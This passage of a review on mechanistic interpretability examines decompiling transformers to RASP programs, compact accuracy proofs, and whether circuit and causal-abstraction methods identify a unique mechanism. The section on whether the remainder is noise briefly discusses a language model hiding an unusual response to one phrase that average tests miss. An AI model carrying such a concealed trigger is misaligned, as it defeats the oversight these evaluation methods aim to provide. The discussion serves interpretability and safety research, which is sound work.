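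Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, measured agreement. They worked with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and translated them into a version of RASP, a family of programming languages that mirror what a transformer does. The language has four main operations:

- **Select** scores how relevant each earlier position in the text is to the current one.
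- **Aggregate** averages a variable over those positions, weighted by the scores.
- **Element-wise operations** apply a function to each position separately.
- **Project** turns a variable into a score for each possible next token.

Select and aggregate together correspond to an attention head, and an element-wise operation corresponds to a feed-forward block. Every program starts with two variables, the tokens and their positions.

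A transformer's normalisation layers rescale its activity by an amount that depends on the input. If replacing that amount with a constant doesn't change the outputs, the transformer can be translated into a program with exactly the same outputs, and Huang and colleagues show how to write that program from the transformer's parameters.

The program needs a separate variable for every route that information can take through the network. With four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, from 2 at the start to 20,000 after four layers. Each head also needs a select line for every pair of variables it might compare, so the fourth layer alone needs 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, of these lines. The whole program has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer model, so although it is exact, it is no more readable than a gate-by-gate copy of a netlist.

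Huang and colleagues therefore prune it by training a switch for each connection, with a penalty for every connection kept and another for changing the model's output probabilities. A learned constant replaces whatever a switch turns off. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they prune connections between whole heads and blocks before separating the individual routes. They then try to replace the remaining tables of numbers with ready-made operations such as "same token" or "previous position".

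The pruned program no longer has to match the model exactly. Its match accuracy is the share of inputs on which it makes the same prediction as the model at every position where the model was trained to predict. Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if some program reaches 90% match accuracy, and they keep the shortest program that does.

For the task of naming the most frequent letter in a string, both the 56-line program and the 16-million-line program shrink to three lines. In plain words, they are:

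```
share      = how often each letter has occurred so far
score      = each letter's share
prediction = the letter with the highest score
```

Huang and colleagues trained the models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The table gives the agreement of the final programs, which include the ready-made operations.

| Task | Model's accuracy at 101–150 tokens | Program's agreement with the model |
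|---|---|---|
| Name the most frequent letter | 98% | 99% |
| List the allowed next symbols in brackets nested up to 4 deep | 98% | 99% |
| Copy a list that has no repeats | 99% | 94% |
| Sort a list of numbers | 100% | 90% |
| Count from one number to another | 99% | 86% |
| Take three interleaved majority votes | 92% | 80% |
| List the allowed next symbols in brackets nested up to 3 deep | 100% | No program |
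| Say whether the number of 1s is even | 63% | No program |
| Add binary numbers | 0% | No program |

Most tasks with a model that generalised to longer inputs yielded programs. Of 11 algorithmic tasks, eight had such a model, and all eight yielded programs. Of 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule, such as balanced brackets), 14 had such a model, and nine of those yielded programs. The six tasks without such a model yielded none.

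Huang and colleagues regard these failures as a finding about the models, which may well rely on tangled shortcuts that no short program captures. Some evidence supports this. Six models were nearly perfect at the training lengths but poor at longer ones. Comparing program and model only at the training lengths made three of the six decompilable, but the other three still had a match accuracy near zero.

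The bracket results show that a failure can also come from the method. The model for depth 3 generalised perfectly, but the method extracted no program from it because a constant could not replace its normalisation. A short algorithm for depth 3 probably exists, since the models for depths 2, 4 and 12 all yielded programs.

### What would 90% agreement mean for a decompiler?

Someone testing a decompiler would reject a decompiled function after confirming one difference from the original. If the two differed on 10% of random inputs, 29 random tests would find a difference with 95% probability.

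Match accuracy is much stricter, though, for tasks with long outputs. A program that copies 100 tokens agrees with the model on an input only if all 100 match. If errors at different positions were independent, 90% agreement on whole inputs would require about 99.9% agreement on single tokens. A task with a one-token answer requires only 90%, so the same threshold allows an error rate per token about a hundred times higher.

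Where the disagreements fall also matters. For most tasks, the input lengths were spread evenly up to 150 tokens, so a program could disagree with the model on every input longer than 135 tokens and still pass. That would be a problem because the programs are meant to explain how models handle long inputs. Huang and colleagues could rule this out by reporting agreement separately for each range of lengths.

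The 90% threshold was chosen "based on common sense". Keeping the shortest program that passes favours programs near the threshold, although the average agreement was 95%. In two cases, using ready-made operations to make the program more readable lowered agreement, from 94% to 86% for counting and from 92% to 80% for the majority votes, so neither final program meets the 90% standard.

The reported 94% agreement between the model and the copying program is hard to reconcile with their accuracies. The model copies lists correctly more than 99% of the time, and the program's accuracy rounds to 100%, so on the same inputs the two would have to agree at least 98% of the time. Presumably the figures come from different inputs or settings, and a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing those.

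### Proving a minimum accuracy

A description can also help to prove something about the network itself. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach. It proves that a certain calculation on the parameters never gives a figure above the network's true accuracy, whatever the parameters are. The description suggests shortcuts for the calculation. If the description is wrong, the figure will be low but still a valid lower bound. The description therefore stays outside the trusted base, like the unproved programs that propose source code in DeCompCert.

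Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. Each network had one attention head and no feed-forward block. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

Running the network on every input proves this figure exactly but uses no understanding of how the network works. A faster proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input (17, 60, 5, 32), these include (17, 60, 17, 32) and (5, 60, 5, 32). If the network is right on all such sequences made from the input's own numbers, it must be right on the input, because attention takes a weighted average, and an average can't be worse than the worst of the values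 averaged. The computation this proof needs grows with the cube of the number of possible values, so Gross and colleagues call it cubic.

The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by assuming that each number well below the largest does as much harm as any such number could. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal, or worst-case, ablation. Unlike an ordinary ablation test, it replaces unexplained activity with whatever values would hurt the network's performance most.

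| Proof | Estimated arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cheaper bound on the attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% |

A bound of 95.3% means the proof establishes that the network is right on at least 95.3% of inputs. The other 4.7% is about 790,000 inputs, but the average network gets only about 13,000 inputs wrong. It answers the rest correctly, but the proof fails to establish this.

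The number of operations serves the same purpose here as the compression score R did for recovered chip designs. Running every input corresponds to the gate-by-gate copy, and a description gets credit only if it shortens the proof without making the bound much worse. Gross and colleagues found that the bound depends on how good the description is. One of their shortcuts assumes that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. Among proofs of the same type, the bound tended to be higher for networks that fit this assumption more closely.

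However, these proofs concern the right answer rather than the network's own answer. An analyst could not learn from a 95.3% bound which wrong answers the network gives, whereas engineers expect a decompiler to reproduce a program's bugs.

### Why small errors produce empty bounds

The drop from 95.3% to 70.2% comes from assuming the worst about several things separately. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, f = y and g = z − y, where y is 0 or 10 and z is 0 or 1. The sum equals z, so it can't fall below 0. Bounding the parts separately gives −10, because the lowest value of f is 0, when y is 0, and the lowest value of g is −10, when y is 10, even though y can't have both values at once.

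Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by averaging g over z and moving that average from g into f before taking the two worst cases. In the example, f becomes 0.5, the rest of g is at least −0.5, and the bound is 0. Without this step, their sub-cubic proof establishes an average accuracy of only 34.9%.

The step works because they know what the two parts have in common, but nobody knows what unexplained errors have in common. The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying four matrices together. One pattern in the product is about 620 times larger than the next, so keeping only that pattern causes little error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would take less computation. But when Gross and colleagues did this and assumed the worst about how the four errors combined, they overestimated the total error by orders of magnitude, and the accuracy bound became trivial.

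The gap between typical and worst-case error widens quickly as errors add up. A thousand errors of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3, but they could add up to 10. If the right answer leads by 1, the network is safe in practice, but a proof that assumes the worst case fails. Later layers can widen the gap further. If each of ten layers could at most triple an incoming error, the worst case would grow by a factor of 59,049, even if real errors mostly cancelled.

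Errors are easier to bound when their structure is known. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that add modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. These networks place each number on several circles, each with its own frequency (how many times the numbers 0 to 58 go round it). A feed-forward block of 512 neurons then has to double an angle. Earlier researchers had confirmed this only by trying every input.

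Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts like one rectangle in a textbook approximation of the area under a curve, and the total area is the result the network needs. Because the curve's slope never exceeds 2, n evenly spaced rectangles miss the true area by at most 2π²/n. With 100 neurons, the error is at most about 0.2, while the area can be as large as 4/3. This bound shrinks as neurons are added, whereas a bound on many unexplained errors grows with each additional error.

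Nobody has found a comparable structure for most of the noise in larger networks. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors fail to build up across layers. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare several interpretability methods using criteria from the philosophy of science and judge compact proofs promising. But they report that nobody knows how to scale the method to much larger models and still get informative bounds. Their favourable verdict is not fully independent, because Jaburi had already co-written a paper that uses the method.

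### What a failed bound can reveal

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used proofs to judge competing explanations of networks that learn to combine permutations. Each network receives two of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects and must output the result of doing one after the other. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently, and ordinary experiments had not settled which explanation was right.

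Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation, in which groups of neurons track how each reordering shuffles a small set of vectors. They built an idealised network that follows this explanation exactly. Because the idealised network is symmetric, one run shows how far the right answer leads on all 14,400 pairs of inputs. They also calculated an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 5 and the difference is at most 3, the real network must be right on that pair.

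On 100 networks, this method proved an accuracy of at least 50.4% on average in 0.75 seconds, while running every input proved 100% in 2.20 seconds. The average is misleading because the bound was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks really did depart from the explanation. In some, a vector that should have been constant across a group of neurons varied, and in others, some required neurons were missing.

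The average bound was 91.7% for the 55 networks without either fault. But Wu and colleagues identified the faults after seeing which bounds had failed, so 50.4% is the fairer score for the explanation as they first stated it. Still, they learned something from the failures that a high average on an ablation test might have hidden.

A proof based on one of the earlier explanations gave a bound of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues do not regard this as strong evidence against that explanation, which makes correct observations about individual neurons. Turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and some of the choices made here may have been needlessly pessimistic.

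Intervention experiments have the opposite weakness, because they can seem to support a false explanation. The earlier team had supported its explanation with interventions on the network. Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network for which the explanation could not be true, and the results pointed in the same direction. A successful intervention may therefore be little evidence for an explanation, whereas a good bound is strong evidence for it, even though a bad bound is only weak evidence against it.

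### Is the remainder noise?

Researchers willing to ignore the remainder can cite cases where removing it changes almost nothing. In the networks that find the largest of four numbers, part of the attention score depends on the order of the numbers. When Gross and colleagues set this part to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. The three-line program for the most frequent letter agreed with its four-layer model on practically every input tested, so almost all of the 16 million lines were irrelevant to that task. A description can also contain too much. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that some of the features found by sparse autoencoders, which break activity down into simpler components, have little effect on what the model goes on to do.

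The modular addition networks provide the best evidence on the other side. To add two numbers, such a network averages their points on a circle and uses the direction of the average. If the points are almost opposite each other, the average falls close to the centre and has hardly any direction, so the main algorithm gives a very weak answer.

For most neurons, one frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variation in the neuron's input and more than 98% of the variation in its output weights. Yip and colleagues found that the small remainder includes secondary frequencies, at twice the main ones, which the networks use to compensate where the main algorithm fails. They were investigating the known puzzle of why the networks' output scores fitted a different algorithm better than the one the networks supposedly used. Without that clue, they might have dismissed the secondary frequencies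 as noise.

Average accuracy cannot settle the matter. A rise of 0.01 percentage points is a net gain of about 1,700 correct answers across the 16.8 million inputs, so removing the order-dependent part could have corrected many answers and spoiled nearly as many others. Similarly, the neural circuit for the name task had a high faithfulness score even though it failed to reproduce most of the model's errors.

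Toy tasks are also unlikely to reveal rare behaviour. Finding the largest of four numbers doesn't require a network to treat one input in a million differently. A language model might have learned to respond unusually to one particular phrase, which would barely affect any average. Finding that the remainder is harmless in the toy networks is therefore only weak evidence that it is harmless in a language model.

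How much this matters depends on what the description is for. A researcher who wants to predict ordinary behaviour can accept an unexplained remainder that changes 1% of answers, but someone who wants to rule out a hidden response can't, because that response could be among the 1%. Similarly, a parser that has passed a million tests can still fail on an input an attacker chooses. Yip and colleagues argue that every unexplained part leaves free parameters in the description, which weaken anomaly detection and any worst-case guarantee.

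However, a worst-case standard, applied strictly, would reject accurate descriptions along with bad ones, because it currently gives uninformative bounds even for small networks whose noise does no visible harm. Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing it to typical-case guarantees, based on work that presumes quantities are independent unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. For the thousand small errors above, this would give a total of about 0.3 instead of 10. This would help with noise but not with hidden responses, because a hidden response would depend on many small contributions adding up in the same direction on one input, which the presumption of independence excludes.

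### What an error statement should contain

Most short descriptions of a network cannot match it exactly, so an author should state the error precisely enough for a reader to judge it. The evidence suggests reporting the error measure, the distribution of inputs, the worst-case error, and how the error grows when the description is combined with others.

| | Program for the most frequent letter (Huang and colleagues) | Cubic proof for the largest of four numbers (Gross and colleagues) |
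|---|---|---|
| Measure | Same answer as the model | Right answer |
| Distribution | Random strings of up to 150 tokens | All 16,777,216 inputs, equally weighted |
| Result | 99% in a sample | At least 95.3%, proved |
| Worst case | Unknown | Any error is possible on the unproved inputs |
| Combination with other parts | Not stated | Not needed, as the proof covers the whole network |

The author should state whether the measure compares the description's output with the right answer or with the network's answer, and whether one wrong token makes the whole input count as wrong. The distribution should be reported with the number of samples and a breakdown by any feature the claim depends on, such as length. If nobody has bounded the worst case, the author can at least report the worst result found in a deliberate search. The certified image circuits described earlier have a bound on the maximum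 difference in score, but it covers only small regions around three images at a time.

Authors rarely state how errors combine, although the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a network consists of part A followed by part B, and an analyst has a description of each. If the description of A is wrong on 10% of inputs and the description of B is wrong on 10% of the values that A actually sends it, the joint description is wrong on at most 20%. For numerical errors, let a be the largest error in the description of A, let b be the largest error in the description of B, and suppose that B magnifies a difference in its input by at most a factor L. Then

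total error ≤ L·a + b,

provided that b also covers the slightly wrong values that the description of A produces. Patching experiments do not supply L, so the analyst would have to calculate or measure it separately.

By this arithmetic, five descriptions that are each right 90% of the time guarantee only 50% agreement with the network when joined in a chain, and ten guarantee none. If their errors were independent and never cancelled, ten would still agree with the network about 35% of the time. To describe a large network by combining separately tested neural circuits, an analyst would need the description of each circuit to be far more accurate than the 90% that Huang and colleagues required of a complete program.

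## Does a matching description identify the mechanism?

The corrected triangular-number formula showed that a description can get every output right and still name the wrong steps. That hardly matters to a decompiler user, who wants code that behaves like the binary, but a claim about the mechanism is false if it names the wrong steps.

The two kinds of description also have different uses. A programmer who wants to change a program can edit the recovered source and recompile it, and the change takes effect even if the original worked differently. But a researcher who wants to change a network usually edits the network itself, using the description as a guide. If the description names the wrong parts, the edit may do nothing.

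### Two pathways to one answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, both copy X, and the output is Y = A OR B, so Y always equals X.

Suppose a researcher tests each possible neural circuit by setting every part outside it to 0. The circuit with only A, the circuit with only B, and the circuit with both all give the right output on both inputs. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A alone and B alone, because A and B play identical roles and any rule that treats them alike will give them the same score.

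Setting one part directly settles whether a matching description identifies the mechanism. In the table, X is 0, and changing a part has no effect on a circuit that leaves that part out.

| Change | Network's output | Circuit A | Circuit B | Circuit A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both parts predicts the network's output each time. Here the researcher knew which parts to change. But in a large network, some spare routes may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody has a general way to find the interventions that would reveal them.

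An intervention can reveal a difference that never shows up in normal use. If the output in the example were "A and B" instead of "A or B", Y would still equal X, because A and B always agree in normal use. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 distinguishes the two gates, since "or" gives 1 and "and" gives 0. A hardware engineer would treat the gates as interchangeable here, just as sequential equivalence checking ignores states that a controller can't reach. But the interpretability researcher is asking how the network is built, and the answer may depend on states it never enters.

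### Counting the explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

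They then tried to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. Each circuit had 535.8 valid readings on average, or about 45,500 in total. For example, a neuron that adds the two inputs outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four input pairs. It is an OR gate if any value above 0.5 counts as "true", but an AND gate if only values above 1.5 do. The readings of later neurons have to be consistent with that choice, which eliminates some combinations but evidently leaves many.

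Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. When they tested these mappings by swapping activity between inputs, 159 had perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

The number of circuit readings grew with the size of the network. The median network had 38 with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

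These totals overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons, and they count a circuit separately from the same circuit with an unnecessary neuron added. By that method, the two-pathway network has three circuits, where most people would see one mechanism with a spare pathway. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss, because two different algorithms both passed a test of the network's internal steps.

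### Many circuits in a language model

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in GPT-2. Their search learned which edges to keep, set everything else to zero, and penalized reusing edges from circuits it had already found. On the name task, it found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both preferred the right name on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either circuit. On eight other tasks or task variants, the overlap between a pair of good circuits ranged from 5.1% to 11%.

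Chen and colleagues describe such overlaps as close to chance. For the name task, two random circuits of those sizes would share about 46 edges. The circuits found share 96, which is roughly double but still very few.

Across 20 searches on the name task, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit and only 11 appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits don't converge on a common core. But each circuit contained about 3% of the network's edges, so if the searches had picked edges at random, practically no edge would have appeared in all 20. The shared edges are also unusually useful. A circuit made of only those 11 edges still chose the right name more than 90% of the time, and three of them alone were enough for 86.7% accuracy. Removing those three from the discovered circuits cut their accuracy to 52.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

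Chen and colleagues address this by comparing the two forms of prompt, which differ in the order of the names. With the three edges banned, they still found sparse circuits that worked for each form separately, but no good circuit for both together. In the full model, cutting any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but cutting any two lowered it to about 31%. The difference is odd because the three edges form a single chain, and cutting one already breaks it.

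They also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. If each edge adds a little to the right answer's lead, many different sets of edges will add up to nearly the same total. Suppose 20 edges each add 0.1, and the answer is secure once its lead reaches 1.0. Any ten edges are enough, and there are 184,756 ways to choose them. Each choice would pass as a circuit, yet the best description of this network is surely that 20 edges contribute equally.

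### Different circuits, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, although Jingcheng Niu co-wrote both papers. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after A B C D, some other words and then A B C. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They searched for circuits three times per condition in each of five models from the open Pythia family, producing the 75 circuits mentioned earlier.

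In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined edges on average, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. The gap is small but statistically reliable. To test whether it means the model handles rare and common words differently, the researchers took the core of edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found for only one band. Accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others, so the added edges helped almost equally on all bands.

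They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying a word from the prompt after one cue and recalling a memorised pair after another. Ablations had already shown that six of these models used different parts for the two rules, and the circuit tests detected the difference in all six.

One of their experiments is weaker support than it looks. They replaced all the activity at the prediction position with activity from a sequence of words in a different band. In the four larger models, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time. But late in the network, the activity at that position already contains the answer, so the swap could succeed even if the model had computed the two answers in different ways.

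The two papers disagree partly because they measure the shared core differently. In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, while those common to at least three conditions recovered nearly all of it. Chen and colleagues counted only edges common to all 20 circuits, which will miss a mechanism whose parts can substitute for one another.

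Their scoring also put few constraints on the search, because a circuit only had to prefer one name to the other. In another experiment, they used a method that can match either the right answer or the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 6% when matching the answer and 34% when matching all the probabilities. Chen and colleagues attribute the higher figure to edges that preserve the model's general output and have little to do with the task. The higher figure also suggests that fewer circuits qualify when the match in behaviour must be stricter.

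Both papers show that two different lists of edges are poor evidence of two mechanisms. For the same reason, finding one list that works doesn't establish what the mechanism is. Neither paper shows GPT-2 or Pythia using two different algorithms for one task.

### Testing the steps by swapping activity

A natural remedy is to require the inner steps to match as well as the outputs. Causal abstraction formalizes this as a mapping from the network's activity to the variables of a simpler algorithm, where changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect as the corresponding change in the network. Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, which earlier sections described for a network that carries digits.

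Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. Under account P, it adds a and b first and then adds c, while under account Q it adds b and c first and then adds a. Testing outputs can't distinguish the two accounts, since both give the same total. A researcher finds a neuron that seems to hold the intermediate sum, runs the network on (1, 2, 3), and replaces that neuron's activity with its activity on (4, 5, 7).

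- If the neuron holds a + b, the output should be (4 + 5) + 3 = 12.
- If it holds b + c, the output should be 1 + (5 + 7) = 13.

An output of 12 refutes the claim that this neuron holds b + c, but it doesn't rule out account Q altogether, because another part of the network might hold b + c.

The usual score is the share of such swaps that come out as predicted. Let N be the network, H the algorithm, x the original input and x′ the input that supplies the replacement. If the neurons V stand for the variable v, then

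score = Pr[ N(x, with V set as on x′) = H(x, with v set as on x′) ].

A perfect score means every swap tested had the predicted effect on the output. The score doesn't directly compare the algorithm's intermediate values with the network's.

### Four axioms for a mechanism claim

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) adds that comparison. The method borrows from abstract interpretation, a way of analysing programs with simplified values. The analyst divides the network and the description into the same number of steps and supplies two kinds of function. An α function maps the network's activity to a symbol, and a γ function maps a symbol back to activity. Four conditions must then hold on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs.

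| Axiom | What the analyst compares |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The network's activity after step i, read by α, with the description's own state after step i |
| Component equivalence | The same activity, read by α, with the result of applying only the description's step i to the network's previous state |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's normal output with its output when the description carries out every step up to i |
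| Component replaceability | The network's normal output with its output when the description carries out only step i |

The two prefix conditions are there because small errors in single steps can accumulate.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that determines whether a logical formula is satisfiable. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₂", and up to five variables. It is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The network was right 99.76% of the time. According to their description, the first layer collects the two halves of each clause. Then 34 neurons each evaluate the formula on certain assignments, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

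The paper describes what the 34 neurons do in two ways. In the simple version, each neuron has a list of assignments and becomes active if any of them satisfies the formula. The detailed version uses decision trees, so an assignment can also make a neuron less active.

| Error rate (95% upper bound) | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Description wrong about the state of at least one neuron | 30.9% | 18.2% |
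| Network's answer changes when the description replaces these steps | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The detailed version describes the neurons better than the simple version does, but it preserves the answers less well. An analyst who checked only the final answers would have chosen the worse account of the inner steps. This is good evidence for checking the intermediate states directly.

The results also depend on choices in α and γ. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active if its activation exceeded 0.5, but γ set active neurons to 2. Without this boost, replacing the steps changed 13.5% of answers for the simple lists and 24.9% for the decision trees. How strongly the neurons activate evidently matters, and a yes-or-no description omits it.

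An earlier published account of a second network, which adds modulo 113, matched the network perfectly as long as two intermediate states counted as equal whenever they had the same effect on later steps. When Palumbo and colleagues instead rounded the values at the second step to one decimal place, the error bound was 100%.

### What a simulation relation doesn't have to prove

Component equivalence closely resembles the step condition in DeCompCert's simulation relations. DeCompCert proves its condition for every state covered by the relation, whereas Palumbo and colleagues estimate an error rate from a sample. They found no errors for the first layer on 80,000 test formulas, which by the 3/n bound limits the error rate to about 0.004%.

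The relation also serves a different purpose in each case. DeCompCert uses it to prove something about observable behaviour, so any relation that satisfies the conditions will do, however strange. A mechanism claim includes the pairing of activity with variables, so a strange pairing could satisfy every condition and still misdescribe the network.

### When the mapping does the work

The three-number example shows how this can happen. Suppose the network's hidden layer holds s = a + b, along with b and c, and the output is s + c. This network plainly adds a and b first, and account P passes every swap. But a researcher can make account Q pass too. They define its intermediate value as b + c, and to set that value to v, they change the stored c to v − b and leave s and b alone. The output is then

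s + (v − b) = a + v,

exactly as account Q predicts. On the input (1, 2, 3) with v = 12, the layer changes from (3, 2, 3) to (3, 2, 10), and the output is 13. Both accounts get a perfect score.

That mapping only adds and subtracts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if mappings can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be mapped to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable. Roughly, this is because as long as a layer's activity still distinguishes the inputs, a powerful enough mapping can recover the input, run the algorithm itself, and write back whatever activity gives the desired output. The score would then depend only on what the mapping can compute and give no information about the network.

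The four axioms have the same weakness because they place no limit on α and γ. Suppose that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and that the description's outputs are correct. Then α could recover the input and return whatever state the description would have reached, and γ could look up an input that leads to that state and return the network's activity on it. All four axioms would hold, whatever steps the description contained. The formula-judging result is informative because Palumbo and colleagues used simple functions for it. For instance, to read a clause, α finds the most similar entry in a list of typical clause activities.

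Researchers usually restrict the mapping to linear functions, on the hypothesis that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues call lifting this restriction a dilemma, because there is then no principled way to balance a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. The restriction has some justification, since attention heads and feed-forward blocks begin by taking weighted sums of the activity they read. But it rests on an assumption about networks that needs its own evidence, and it doesn't guarantee a unique answer, since both accounts of the three-number network passed with linear mappings.

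### Replies to the objection

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the choice of mapping as an ordinary statistical problem. Too limited a class of mappings will miss real structure, and too flexible a class will fit anything. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people expressing emotions. Standard analyses of the time found apparent brain responses to those emotions because they made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

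The paper recommends an equivalent of the dead salmon for neural networks. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on copies of the network with random parameters and asks whether the trained network scores higher. If b of B random copies score at least as well, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1),

so 20 copies are enough for a result below 0.05. In one experiment, simple classifiers read the sentiment of film reviews from the activity of BERT, an early language model. At every layer they did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than the same classifiers applied to 100 randomised copies.

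This check should detect a mapping so flexible that it fits a random network. It can't distinguish between two algorithms that both fit the trained network but not random ones, a problem that may well be more common once researchers use simple mappings.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) respond by defining implementation relative to a stated class of permitted mappings from network to algorithm. At one extreme they describe, the "algorithm" is the complete network and only one mapping is allowed, so only that exact network implements it. At the other, the algorithm specifies no inner steps and every mapping is allowed, so every network with the right outputs implements it. Useful claims lie between these extremes, and researchers who use this definition must at least state where their claim falls.

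### Comparing two models without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva then ask the easier question of whether two models use the same algorithm, without having to identify it. If a small model and a large one did, a researcher could study the small one and apply the findings to the large one. Sun and Toneva treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

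Their procedure, called Congruity, makes variants of each model by altering parts outside the neural circuit for the task, which shouldn't affect the algorithm. It then tests whether a model's internal activity is closer to its own variant's or to the other model's. "Closer" means that a linear function converts one into the other with less error. If the two models use the same algorithm, each result should be about equally likely.

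Each round makes one comparison from each model's side. If s is the number of times in n rounds that a model was at least as close to its own variant, then

Congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

With ten rounds there are 20 comparisons. If the variant is closer in all 20, the score is 0, and if it is closer in ten, the score is 1. However, the score is also a perfect 1 if one model is always closer to its own variant and the other never is, because s is still ten. This could happen if one model's variants differed from each other far more than the other's did. Reporting each model's results separately would reveal it.

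To calibrate the score, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers and two count them. They built 100 networks for each algorithm, with different architectures and parameters. Networks that shared an algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between a sorting and a counting algorithm, so the score also seems to reflect how similar two different algorithms are.

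They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the name task, for which earlier studies had reported different circuits in the two families. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This is encouraging but ambiguous, because models in the same family also share training data and design, which alone could make their activity similar. Comparing two models from the same family that are known to use different algorithms would be a more convincing test. The method also needs a circuit to determine which parts it may alter, and the circuits here came from the earlier studies.

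Sun and Toneva prove bounds that connect similar activity with similar algorithms. These bounds are weakest when very different networks can implement the same algorithm, because similar activity is then weak evidence of which algorithm a network uses. So the choice of permitted mappings affects this method too, even though it doesn't require naming an algorithm.

### Does a description have to be unique?

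Some researchers doubt that uniqueness matters. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does. They cite a dispute over a method that searches for the activity representing a variable. Critics had shown that its interventions could activate normally dormant pathways, so the resulting explanation might misrepresent the mechanism. One reply from defenders was that the explanation could still be used to predict and control the network's behaviour.

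The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe a system in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. Having two descriptions of a network would likewise be no problem if they made the same predictions for every input and every intervention.

Descriptions that survive circuit tests usually fail the pragmatic standard too, if that standard includes control. In the two-pathway network, the circuit with only A predicts every normal output. But someone who relied on it and removed A to stop the network from outputting 1 would fail, because B would still carry the signal. GPT-2 behaves similarly on the name task. The three-edge chain chooses the right name 86.7% of the time by itself, yet cutting any one of its edges in the full model has almost no effect.

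*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests a way to make the pragmatic view strict. The researcher states in advance which questions a description must answer, including questions about interventions, and measures its average error on them. The researcher then reports the best description or, if several tie, all of them, for example by saying that either A or B is enough. When at least one description answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect descriptions. The paper adds that even someone who believes there is one true algorithm needs this step, since the evidence has to single that algorithm out.

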